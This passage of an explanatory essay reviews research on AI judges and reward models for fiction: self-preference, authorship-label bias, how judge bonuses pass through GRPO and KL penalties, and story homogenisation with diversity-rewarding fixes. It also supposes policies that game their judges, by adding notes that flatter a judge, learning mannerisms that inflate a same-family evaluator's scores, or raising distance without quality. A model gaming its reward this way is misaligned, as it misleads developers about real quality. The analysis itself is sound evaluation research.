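That average is less reassuring for a developer who uses only one judge. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average effect was not significant, but it varied across judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark them down.

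Chae and colleagues also take the result as evidence against a preference for familiar text, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But earlier work uses familiarity to mean predictable wording, and in this experiment people had written every sentence in advance. This removed the differences in wording that would make a model's own prose more predictable to it than another model's, so the result is weak evidence about complete stories.

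### What an authorship label does

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, then told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second. It made no difference whether the label was true. Six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores, while Claude and DeepSeek only raised them.

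The size of this effect is surprising because the labels contain no information about the stories. The effect was smaller when the ten judges scored research proposals, where the "own" label raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested a different pair of labels on literary prose. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial bus incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version in each style. They asked 556 people and 13 models which passage better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw reversed labels. In a second study, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with versions written by each of the 14.

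| Share choosing the machine's version | People | 13 models, GPT-4's versions | 14 models, versions by all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Reversed minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points | 25.8 points |

Without labels, the models showed at most a slight preference for machine writing. With labels, they favoured whatever they were told a human had written, and their preferences shifted about two and a half times as much as people's did. Queneau's fame doesn't explain this shift, because it was similar in size when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

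One exercise bans the letter "e". GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times, while Queneau's translator kept to it. The models chose GPT-4's version 28.9% of the time when the labels were correct and 63.9% of the time when they were reversed. People chose it less often when they thought a person had written it. Each of these figures is based on only 30 to 40 judgments, but they suggest that a label can outweigh a broken rule that anyone could spot by reading carefully.

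The models' explanations also changed with the labels. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages under correct and reversed labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages obeyed the rules of the exercise, the model used that argument to favor a different passage 30% of the time, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity. So a rubric may not prevent labels from biasing a judge, particularly if its criteria leave room for interpretation.

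The two studies of labels are compatible, because a judge could give lower scores to text labelled as machine-written in general but not to text labelled as its own. Neither study compared the label "your own" with the label "human".

The simplest precaution during training is not to tell the judge who wrote each story. But a story can still contain clues about its author. A policy might learn to add a note thanking its writing group, and a judge that favours human authors might reward it. Neither study tested this, but developers could easily check for it by removing such notes and scoring the stories again.

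### Poems that break the rules

In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) had six small open models write 15,000 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty. Each model also scored the poems from 1 to 5. Baichuan, GLM and Mistral scored their own poems higher than the other judges did, while DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen scored theirs lower.

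Differences in overall severity could entirely explain why three models appear to favor their own poems and the other three appear to underrate theirs. The same paper reports that Baichuan, GLM and Mistral gave high scores to all the poems, while DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen scored them all strictly. A judge that adds half a point to every poem also adds half a point to its own. Answer rank bias would help to separate self-preference from severity.

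The model judges rated poems by Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek almost equally, but two scholars of classical Chinese poetry preferred Qwen's. They scored 150 poems, with only one scholar scoring each poem, and gave Qwen an average of 4.53, Gemma 3.76 and DeepSeek 3.72. Gemma averaged only 1.72 for following the rules of tone and rhyme, and some of its Chinese poems contained English words.

None of the judges' collective scores reflected this failure. Ma and colleagues call the result an echo chamber and blame overlapping training data, but small models may be bad at checking tones whatever their training data. In either case, averaging the scores didn't correct the mistake, even though the judges came from six different developers. Fiction has no equivalent of a tone pattern, but judges could make a similar shared mistake with plots that look coherent and aren't.

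### Do reward models prefer machine-written stories?

*StoryAlign* reports that existing reward models are significantly worse at picking the best story when a person wrote it than when models wrote all the candidates. The researchers conclude that reward models tend to favour machine-written stories, and suggest that this makes it harder to train models to write like people.

Lower accuracy alone doesn't show that a judge prefers machine writing. The language-model scoring method that the researchers tested was far less accurate on these items, but it didn't favour machine writing overall. It still chose the person's story 54% of the time, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing.

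Some reward models seem to prefer AI-written stories to human-written ones. QRM, for example, chose the right story in only 14.9% of all items. If it followed the general pattern and did worse when the right choice was human-written, it chose the human's story less than 14.9% of the time, well below chance.

The labelling also matters here because it started from the assumption that the human-written story was the best. Klinge and colleagues found that ordinary readers can prefer GPT-4o's stories to prize-winning ones, so a reward model that favours machine writing may match some readers' preferences. The models that wrote StoryAlign's candidates came from several developers, so any such preference would be for machine prose in general rather than for one model family's.

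### Why an equal bonus cancels in training

Suppose a judge recognises its own family's writing and adds two points to it. This has no effect under GRPO, which scores each story relative to others for the same prompt. One policy wrote the whole group, so every score and the group's mean rise by two. The standard deviation and each story's difference from the mean stay the same, so the advantages do too. The bonus also cancels when a judge compares two of the policy's stories directly.

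A preference for familiar text is different, because some of a policy's stories are more predictable than others. Researchers often measure predictability with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A low perplexity means that the judge finds the wording easy to predict. Imagine four stories about a lighthouse keeper. The best has an unusual structure, and the worst opens with a storm and ends with a tearful reconciliation. The judge adds a bonus for typical stories:

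| Story | Quality | Bonus | Score | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unusual structure | 7 | 0 | 7 | +1.41 | −0.58 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D, storm and reconciliation | 5 | 3 | 8 | −1.41 | +1.73 |

Training now reinforces only the worst story. It discourages the best story as strongly as the two in the middle, although the judge scored it correctly.

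Whether a bonus does this much damage depends on its size and on how it relates to quality. For a small update, the group pushes the policy towards better stories only if

variance of quality + covariance of quality and bonus > 0

In the example, the variance is 0.5 and the covariance is −0.75, so the sum is −0.25 and the policy gets worse. If the bonuses were half as large, the sum would be +0.125. Story A would then score 7 and the others 6.5, and A would get the +1.73. If typical stories were also better, the covariance would be positive and the bonus would not make the policy worse.

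The KL penalty gives little protection. If a judge closely related to the starting model assigns a story high probability, the starting model probably would too, so the penalty and the bonus both favor that story.

These numbers are invented. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes self-preference to low perplexity, but none of the experiments described here measured how large the bonus is for complete stories or whether worse stories receive it. Developers could find out by having readers rate a few hundred of the policy's stories, then testing whether perplexity predicts the judge's score among stories readers rated equally.

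### When an equal bonus matters

The bonus no longer cancels when the comparison includes text the policy didn't write. Rajendhran and colleagues add a human-written story to each group but leave its score out of the mean. Suppose the policy's five stories deserve 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and the human story deserves 6. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.63, so the human story should get an advantage of +1.58, before the method reduces its weight. If the judge adds two points to machine writing, the policy's mean becomes 7 and the human story's advantage becomes −1.58, so training would push the policy away from the story that was meant to improve it.

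When a model favours all of a relative's stories equally, that bonus can also enter the reward through preference labels. If the model labels pairs in which only one story is by the relative, it will choose that story too often. A reward model trained on these labels isn't given the author of each story, so it learns the features that distinguish the relative's style. Some of the policy's stories will have more of those features than others, so the bonus will vary from story to story during training. If the labeller had judged the policy's stories directly, the bonus would have been equal and cancelled out.

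### A model that judges itself

Kimi K2, released in 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a prominent example of a model judging its own work. For mathematics and programming, Moonshot used rewards that a program could check. For tasks without such a check, it had the model act as its own critic, according to its Kimi website. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) lists creative writing among these tasks.

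*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) reports that Moonshot first trained K2 as a judge on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. K2 then wrote several responses to each prompt, and another instance of K2 compared them in pairs using three kinds of rubric. One set out core values, such as clarity and conversational fluency. Another contained rules against known tricks, and people wrote the third for particular kinds of task.

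The rules against tricks cover much the same habits that Huang and colleagues blocked with a veto. DigitalOcean reports that a response should not open with praise for the user or explain its own merits. Such rules can have a drawback, because a critic that penalises any self-assessment in a text may favour a confident tone and might also mark down a narrator who doubts the story they are telling.

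Moonshot's other safeguard was to keep updating the critic with results from tasks that a program could check. This should keep the critic accurate on those tasks as the policy improves, but it is less clear how much a critic learns about endings or dialogue from results in mathematics. The core values aren't specific to fiction either, and clarity can be the wrong aim for a story that depends on withholding information.

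K2 compared only its own responses, so a preference for its own writing that applied equally to all of them would have cancelled out, but a preference for typical responses would still have affected its choices. Updating the critic might even strengthen that second preference, since a phrase that becomes common in the policy's writing also becomes familiar to a critic built from the same model. Moonshot's headline results for K2 were for tool use and programming, so they don't show whether self-judging improved its stories.

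Motwani and colleagues' 2026 experiment tests self-judging on fiction more directly. Because the judge was frozen, it couldn't adopt the policy's new habits, but it also couldn't learn to recognise them as faults. Annotators still preferred the trained model's stories, so any self-preference in the judge didn't prevent training from improving them. The annotators didn't compare these stories with ones from a model trained using an unrelated judge of similar ability, which would show how much self-preference limited the improvement.

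### One family in every role

A developer might use the same family of models to label preferences, give rewards and evaluate the result. A taste shared by those models then affects the measurement as well as the training. Suppose training improves a policy's stories by 0.3 points in readers' ratings and also teaches it a mannerism that adds 0.5 points to the family's scores. An evaluator from the family will measure a gain of 0.8 points. If readers don't care about the mannerism, more than half of the reported gain is not an improvement for them.

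An evaluator can also inflate a related model's results against a rival from another developer. If the two models are equally good but the evaluator adds 0.4 to the related model's score on the Bradley-Terry scale, that model will win 60% of the time instead of 50%. Comparing the trained policy with its own starting model avoids this, because both get the same bonus, but the mannerism the policy learned in training still affects the result.

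Using an unrelated evaluator, as Liu, Muston and colleagues did for their final scores, removes the effect of quirks that only one model family has. Judges do differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of its four judges preferred longer responses and one did not. It argues that developers should look at a judge's particular biases as well as its accuracy.

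Model families share training data and preferences, and a judge from a different family can't remove a bias that it shares with the writer. Suppose each judge's bias is the sum of a part that all judges share and a part of its own. If the individual parts are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, averaging nine judges reduces that to 0.2. A shared bias of 0.5 points stays at 0.5 however many judges the developer adds. The scholars who read Gemma's poems found a flaw of this kind that six model judges had missed.

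Human readers can reveal biases that models share, provided they don't know who wrote what. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, authorship labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 points. An effect that large could hide or create a modest gain if annotators know which system wrote each story, as RLCS's annotators may have. Readers who compare stories only after training can show that a gain is smaller than the judge's scores suggest, but they can't undo the judge's effect on the policy.

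## Whether judged rewards make stories more alike

Even an unbiased judge could make a policy's stories more alike, because it scores them one at a time. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 stories. Half are about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, and each of these deserves its score of 8. The other half average 7.5, so the policy's average reward is 7.75. That average would rise to 8 if every story were about Elias, since a story's score doesn't fall when it shares a plot, name or cadence with others.

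Pairwise judging doesn't penalise similarity between stories. The RLCS judge that Li and colleagues built reads two of the policy's stories together, but it only decides which is better. If both have a character called Elias, the name gives neither an advantage. A rubric that rewards originality helps little, since the judge can compare a story with the fiction it was trained on but not with the policy's other stories, which it hasn't read.

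### How half a point becomes 99%

The KL penalty is the only part of the usual objective that resists this. If r(y) is the reward for story y and β is the weight of the penalty, training maximises the average of

r(y) − β log(p(y) / p_start(y))

over the stories that the policy writes. To find the best possible policy, define

p\*(y) = p_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

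β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ p\*)

The first term is fixed and KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy equals p\*. At that optimum, a story's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β).

Suppose the starting model writes three kinds of story equally often, and the judge gives them 8.0, 7.5 and 7.0.

| Kind of story | Score | Share before training | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 |
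|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 33% | 51% | 99.3% |
| B | 7.5 | 33% | 31% | 0.7% |
| C | 7.0 | 33% | 19% | under 0.01% |

At β = 0.1, a half-point lead multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. With the rescaled scores and the penalty that Lee and colleagues used for summaries, the three shares would be 88%, 11% and 1%. Without a penalty, the optimum contains only kind A.

Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so these shares show the direction of change but are not a forecast. GRPO can speed up that change because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which turns the half-point gap in this example into a gap of 1.2.

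This can happen without over-optimisation, since kind A could really be slightly better. But the half-point difference may also be the judge's error, and an error that affects a whole kind of story, such as the preference for typical text, doesn't average out. If readers liked all three kinds equally and the judge slightly favoured A, training would produce the same policy.

Judges are also least reliable when the gaps are small. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests and compared the averages with scores from reward models and judges. The correlation was weaker among responses that people rated about equally. Some drop is inevitable, because any correlation shrinks when the texts differ less in quality. The reason for the unreliability doesn't matter for training, because the formula multiplies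 small gaps either way.

### Lighthouses and rivers

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for a story 5,000 times each, with prompts as bare as "Write a story." Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

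The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The rates in stories people posted on r/WritingPrompts were similar to those in the novels. A detailed prompt leaves a model less room to add recurring elements such as lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but they give figures only for the bare ones.

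Jiang and colleagues studied open-ended requests more generally, including requests for slogans and product descriptions. They had each of 25 models answer 100 requests, 50 times per request, then converted the responses into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with the same meaning should have embeddings with a similarity near 1. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

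These numbers are less dramatic when compared, more fairly, with different answers to the same request. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with responses to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models. Two responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of their similarity.

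Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so they might be nearly as repetitive as the models. Neither group has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) measured repeated phrases instead. In 8 million words and punctuation marks written by people, the number of different four-word sequences was 89% of the total. In the same amount of text written by models, it was 69%. The models used "one of the most" 2,787 times and the people used it 870 times. But these are mixed collections of text rather than stories, and the models would repeat themselves more simply if they had answered fewer prompts than the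 people did. Massaro also compares a 2022 memoir by ChatGPT with *The Education of Henry Adams*, so that comparison is between an early chatbot and a celebrated stylist.

### Which stage of training narrows the stories

A finished model's stories could be alike because of its original training text, the examples it learned to imitate or the preferences it was trained on. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these training stages using OLMo, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage. They gave four copies of the 32B version the openings of more than 3,000 human stories, most of them from the New Yorker, and compared the continuations with the originals. The third copy had been trained on preference pairs, and the fourth had then also been trained with rewards that a program can check. The figures given here are for the New Yorker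 stories.

| Measure | Human | Base model | After imitation | After preference pairs | After checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of shifts in topic | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variance in style between stories, human = 1 | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Unevenness is high when a story dwells on one subject and then jumps to another, and low when it moves in regular steps. The final model's unevenness is 22% below the human level. About a third of that gap was already present in the base model, imitation added another third, and preference training added the rest. Imitation reduced variance in style far more than preference training did, but much of what it removed was erratic variation in the base model, whose variance in style was six times the human level.

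A third measure, closer to what the formula describes, is the variance among five continuations of the same opening by the same model. It fell to 83% of the base model's level after imitation and to around 40% after preference training. So most of the narrowing on a fixed prompt came with preference training.

This is still indirect evidence about AI judges. OLMo's preference pairs cover all the tasks of a general assistant, and Li, Zhu and colleagues didn't examine which data caused the change. The first step is harder to interpret because the base model received only the opening, while the others received an instruction. Imitation data can also make stories more alike, as with the goblins, if the examples come from models that have already learned from preferences.

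Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the lighthouses in the training data of OLMo 3. Their 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for imitation, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. All three figures are far below 88.3%, so the model didn't simply copy the frequencies in its training data. The rising percentages are some evidence that preferences are the cause. But for each preference pair, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the accepted text. If the rejected texts mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs don't train the model to favor lighthouses. An easy next step would be to count the words in the rejected texts too.

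*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that preference tuning increased the variety of words and sentence structures in creative writing but reduced both in programming. This doesn't contradict the lighthouse finding, because a model can vary its sentences and still tell the same story. Any claim that stories became less diverse therefore needs a stated measure of diversity.

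### Paying for difference

If the reward doesn't account for sameness, developers can add a measure of it. An early attempt, *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024), attaches the preference label to a set of responses instead of a single one.

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept the usual pairs and changed how much each one counts. They started from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with each story's score replaced by

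s = β log(p(y) / p_start(y))

Chung and colleagues multiply the loss for each pair by the preferred story's deviation δ, its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt:

loss = −δ × log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected)

They rescale the deviations for each prompt so that the smallest is 0 and the total equals the number of stories. If four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, a simple rescaling gives weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. The policy then learns four times as much from a win by the most unusual story as from a win by either of the middle two, and nothing from a win by the most typical one.

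The researchers trained their models on data from r/WritingPrompts, with upvotes as the labels. They rated quality with a reward model trained on upvotes and measured variety with embeddings. By these measures, the best 8B model's stories were almost as varied as the forum's and close to GPT-4o's in quality. But the researchers used the same embedding models to set the weights and to measure the result, which favours their method.

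Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written the stories. They judged the new model's set more diverse than GPT-4o's in every comparison, and more diverse than plain DPO's by 62% to 26%. They said its set contained the best story by 68% to 24% against GPT-4o and by 50% to 34% against plain DPO, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Asking which set has the best story favours variety, because four different attempts are more likely to include an excellent one. It is a weaker measure of the average story, and summaries don't show how well the stories were written.

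Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, instead select pairs in which a rare good response is preferred to a common poor one. They report 74.6% more diversity in stories at similar win rates. When Chung and colleagues tested this method on their data, it produced less variety than their own method.

Chung and colleagues trained on a fixed set of human stories. They left online training for later work, meaning training in which the policy learns from stories it generates itself. *Creative Priming* (2026) includes an online method as a baseline. This baseline uses GRPO, with a reward that multiplies each response's quality by its difference from the rest of the group.

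In the example with three kinds of story, suppose the difference is 0 between two stories of the same kind and 1 otherwise. In a group with six As, one B and one C, each A differs from two of the seven other stories, so its quality score of 8 becomes a reward of 8 × 2/7 = 2.3. B and C differ from all the others and get their full 7.5 and 7. Training therefore makes A less common until all three kinds get the same reward, at shares of about 38% for A, 34% for B and 29% for C. If the reward were quality alone, training would lead to only As.

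The product creates a new weakness, because a strange story of quality 4 also scores higher than an A in that group. The policy could learn to increase distance without improving quality, and the KL penalty would be the main restraint.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, which isn't specific to fiction, scores the whole group of responses with the determinant of their similarity matrix. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant in the simplest case is 1 − s², which falls from 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 to 0.19 at 0.9 and zero for identical texts. In a larger group, a single duplicated story makes the determinant zero.

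A reward for difference also can't bring back stories the starting model never writes, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) therefore trains the base model further on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning.

All these methods depend on what counts as different. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* looked at a story's emotional arc and how it opens, which word counts and embeddings can miss. For example, a model could change a lighthouse keeper's name and the coast in every story but still end each one in quiet acceptance. Both features still converged in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to training that amplified preferences hidden in the data.

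Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors in five ways, such as telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. Among the responses they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

### Does a reader of one story lose anything?

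Most readers will see only one story, and it is no worse for being similar to the other 999. If the judge is right that lighthouse stories are slightly better, a policy that writes nothing else gives each of these readers its best kind of story. More variety could even give some of them a slightly worse story, of the second-best kind. This argument seems correct for someone who asks only once.

Similarity between stories is a problem for people who ask for more than one. If half of a model's stories contain a lighthouse, as in Hamilton and Mimno's sample, someone who makes the same request five times, with no details, has more than an 80% chance of getting at least two lighthouse stories. The problem is worse for a writer who asks for five ways to continue a draft, because that writer wants different options. In *Narrative Flattening*, the five continuations varied less than half as much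 after preference training as the base model's did.

Readers as a group can also lose variety without any one of them noticing, when each sees only one story. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved individual stories but made them more similar.

Whether returning readers mind the similarity between stories is less certain. *Narrative Flattening* didn't survey readers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted words. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) taught a model to switch into passages that resemble a base model's freer writing, and human annotators rated its output more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3% of cases. Those ratings measure creativity and don't show how someone would feel about reading many similar stories.
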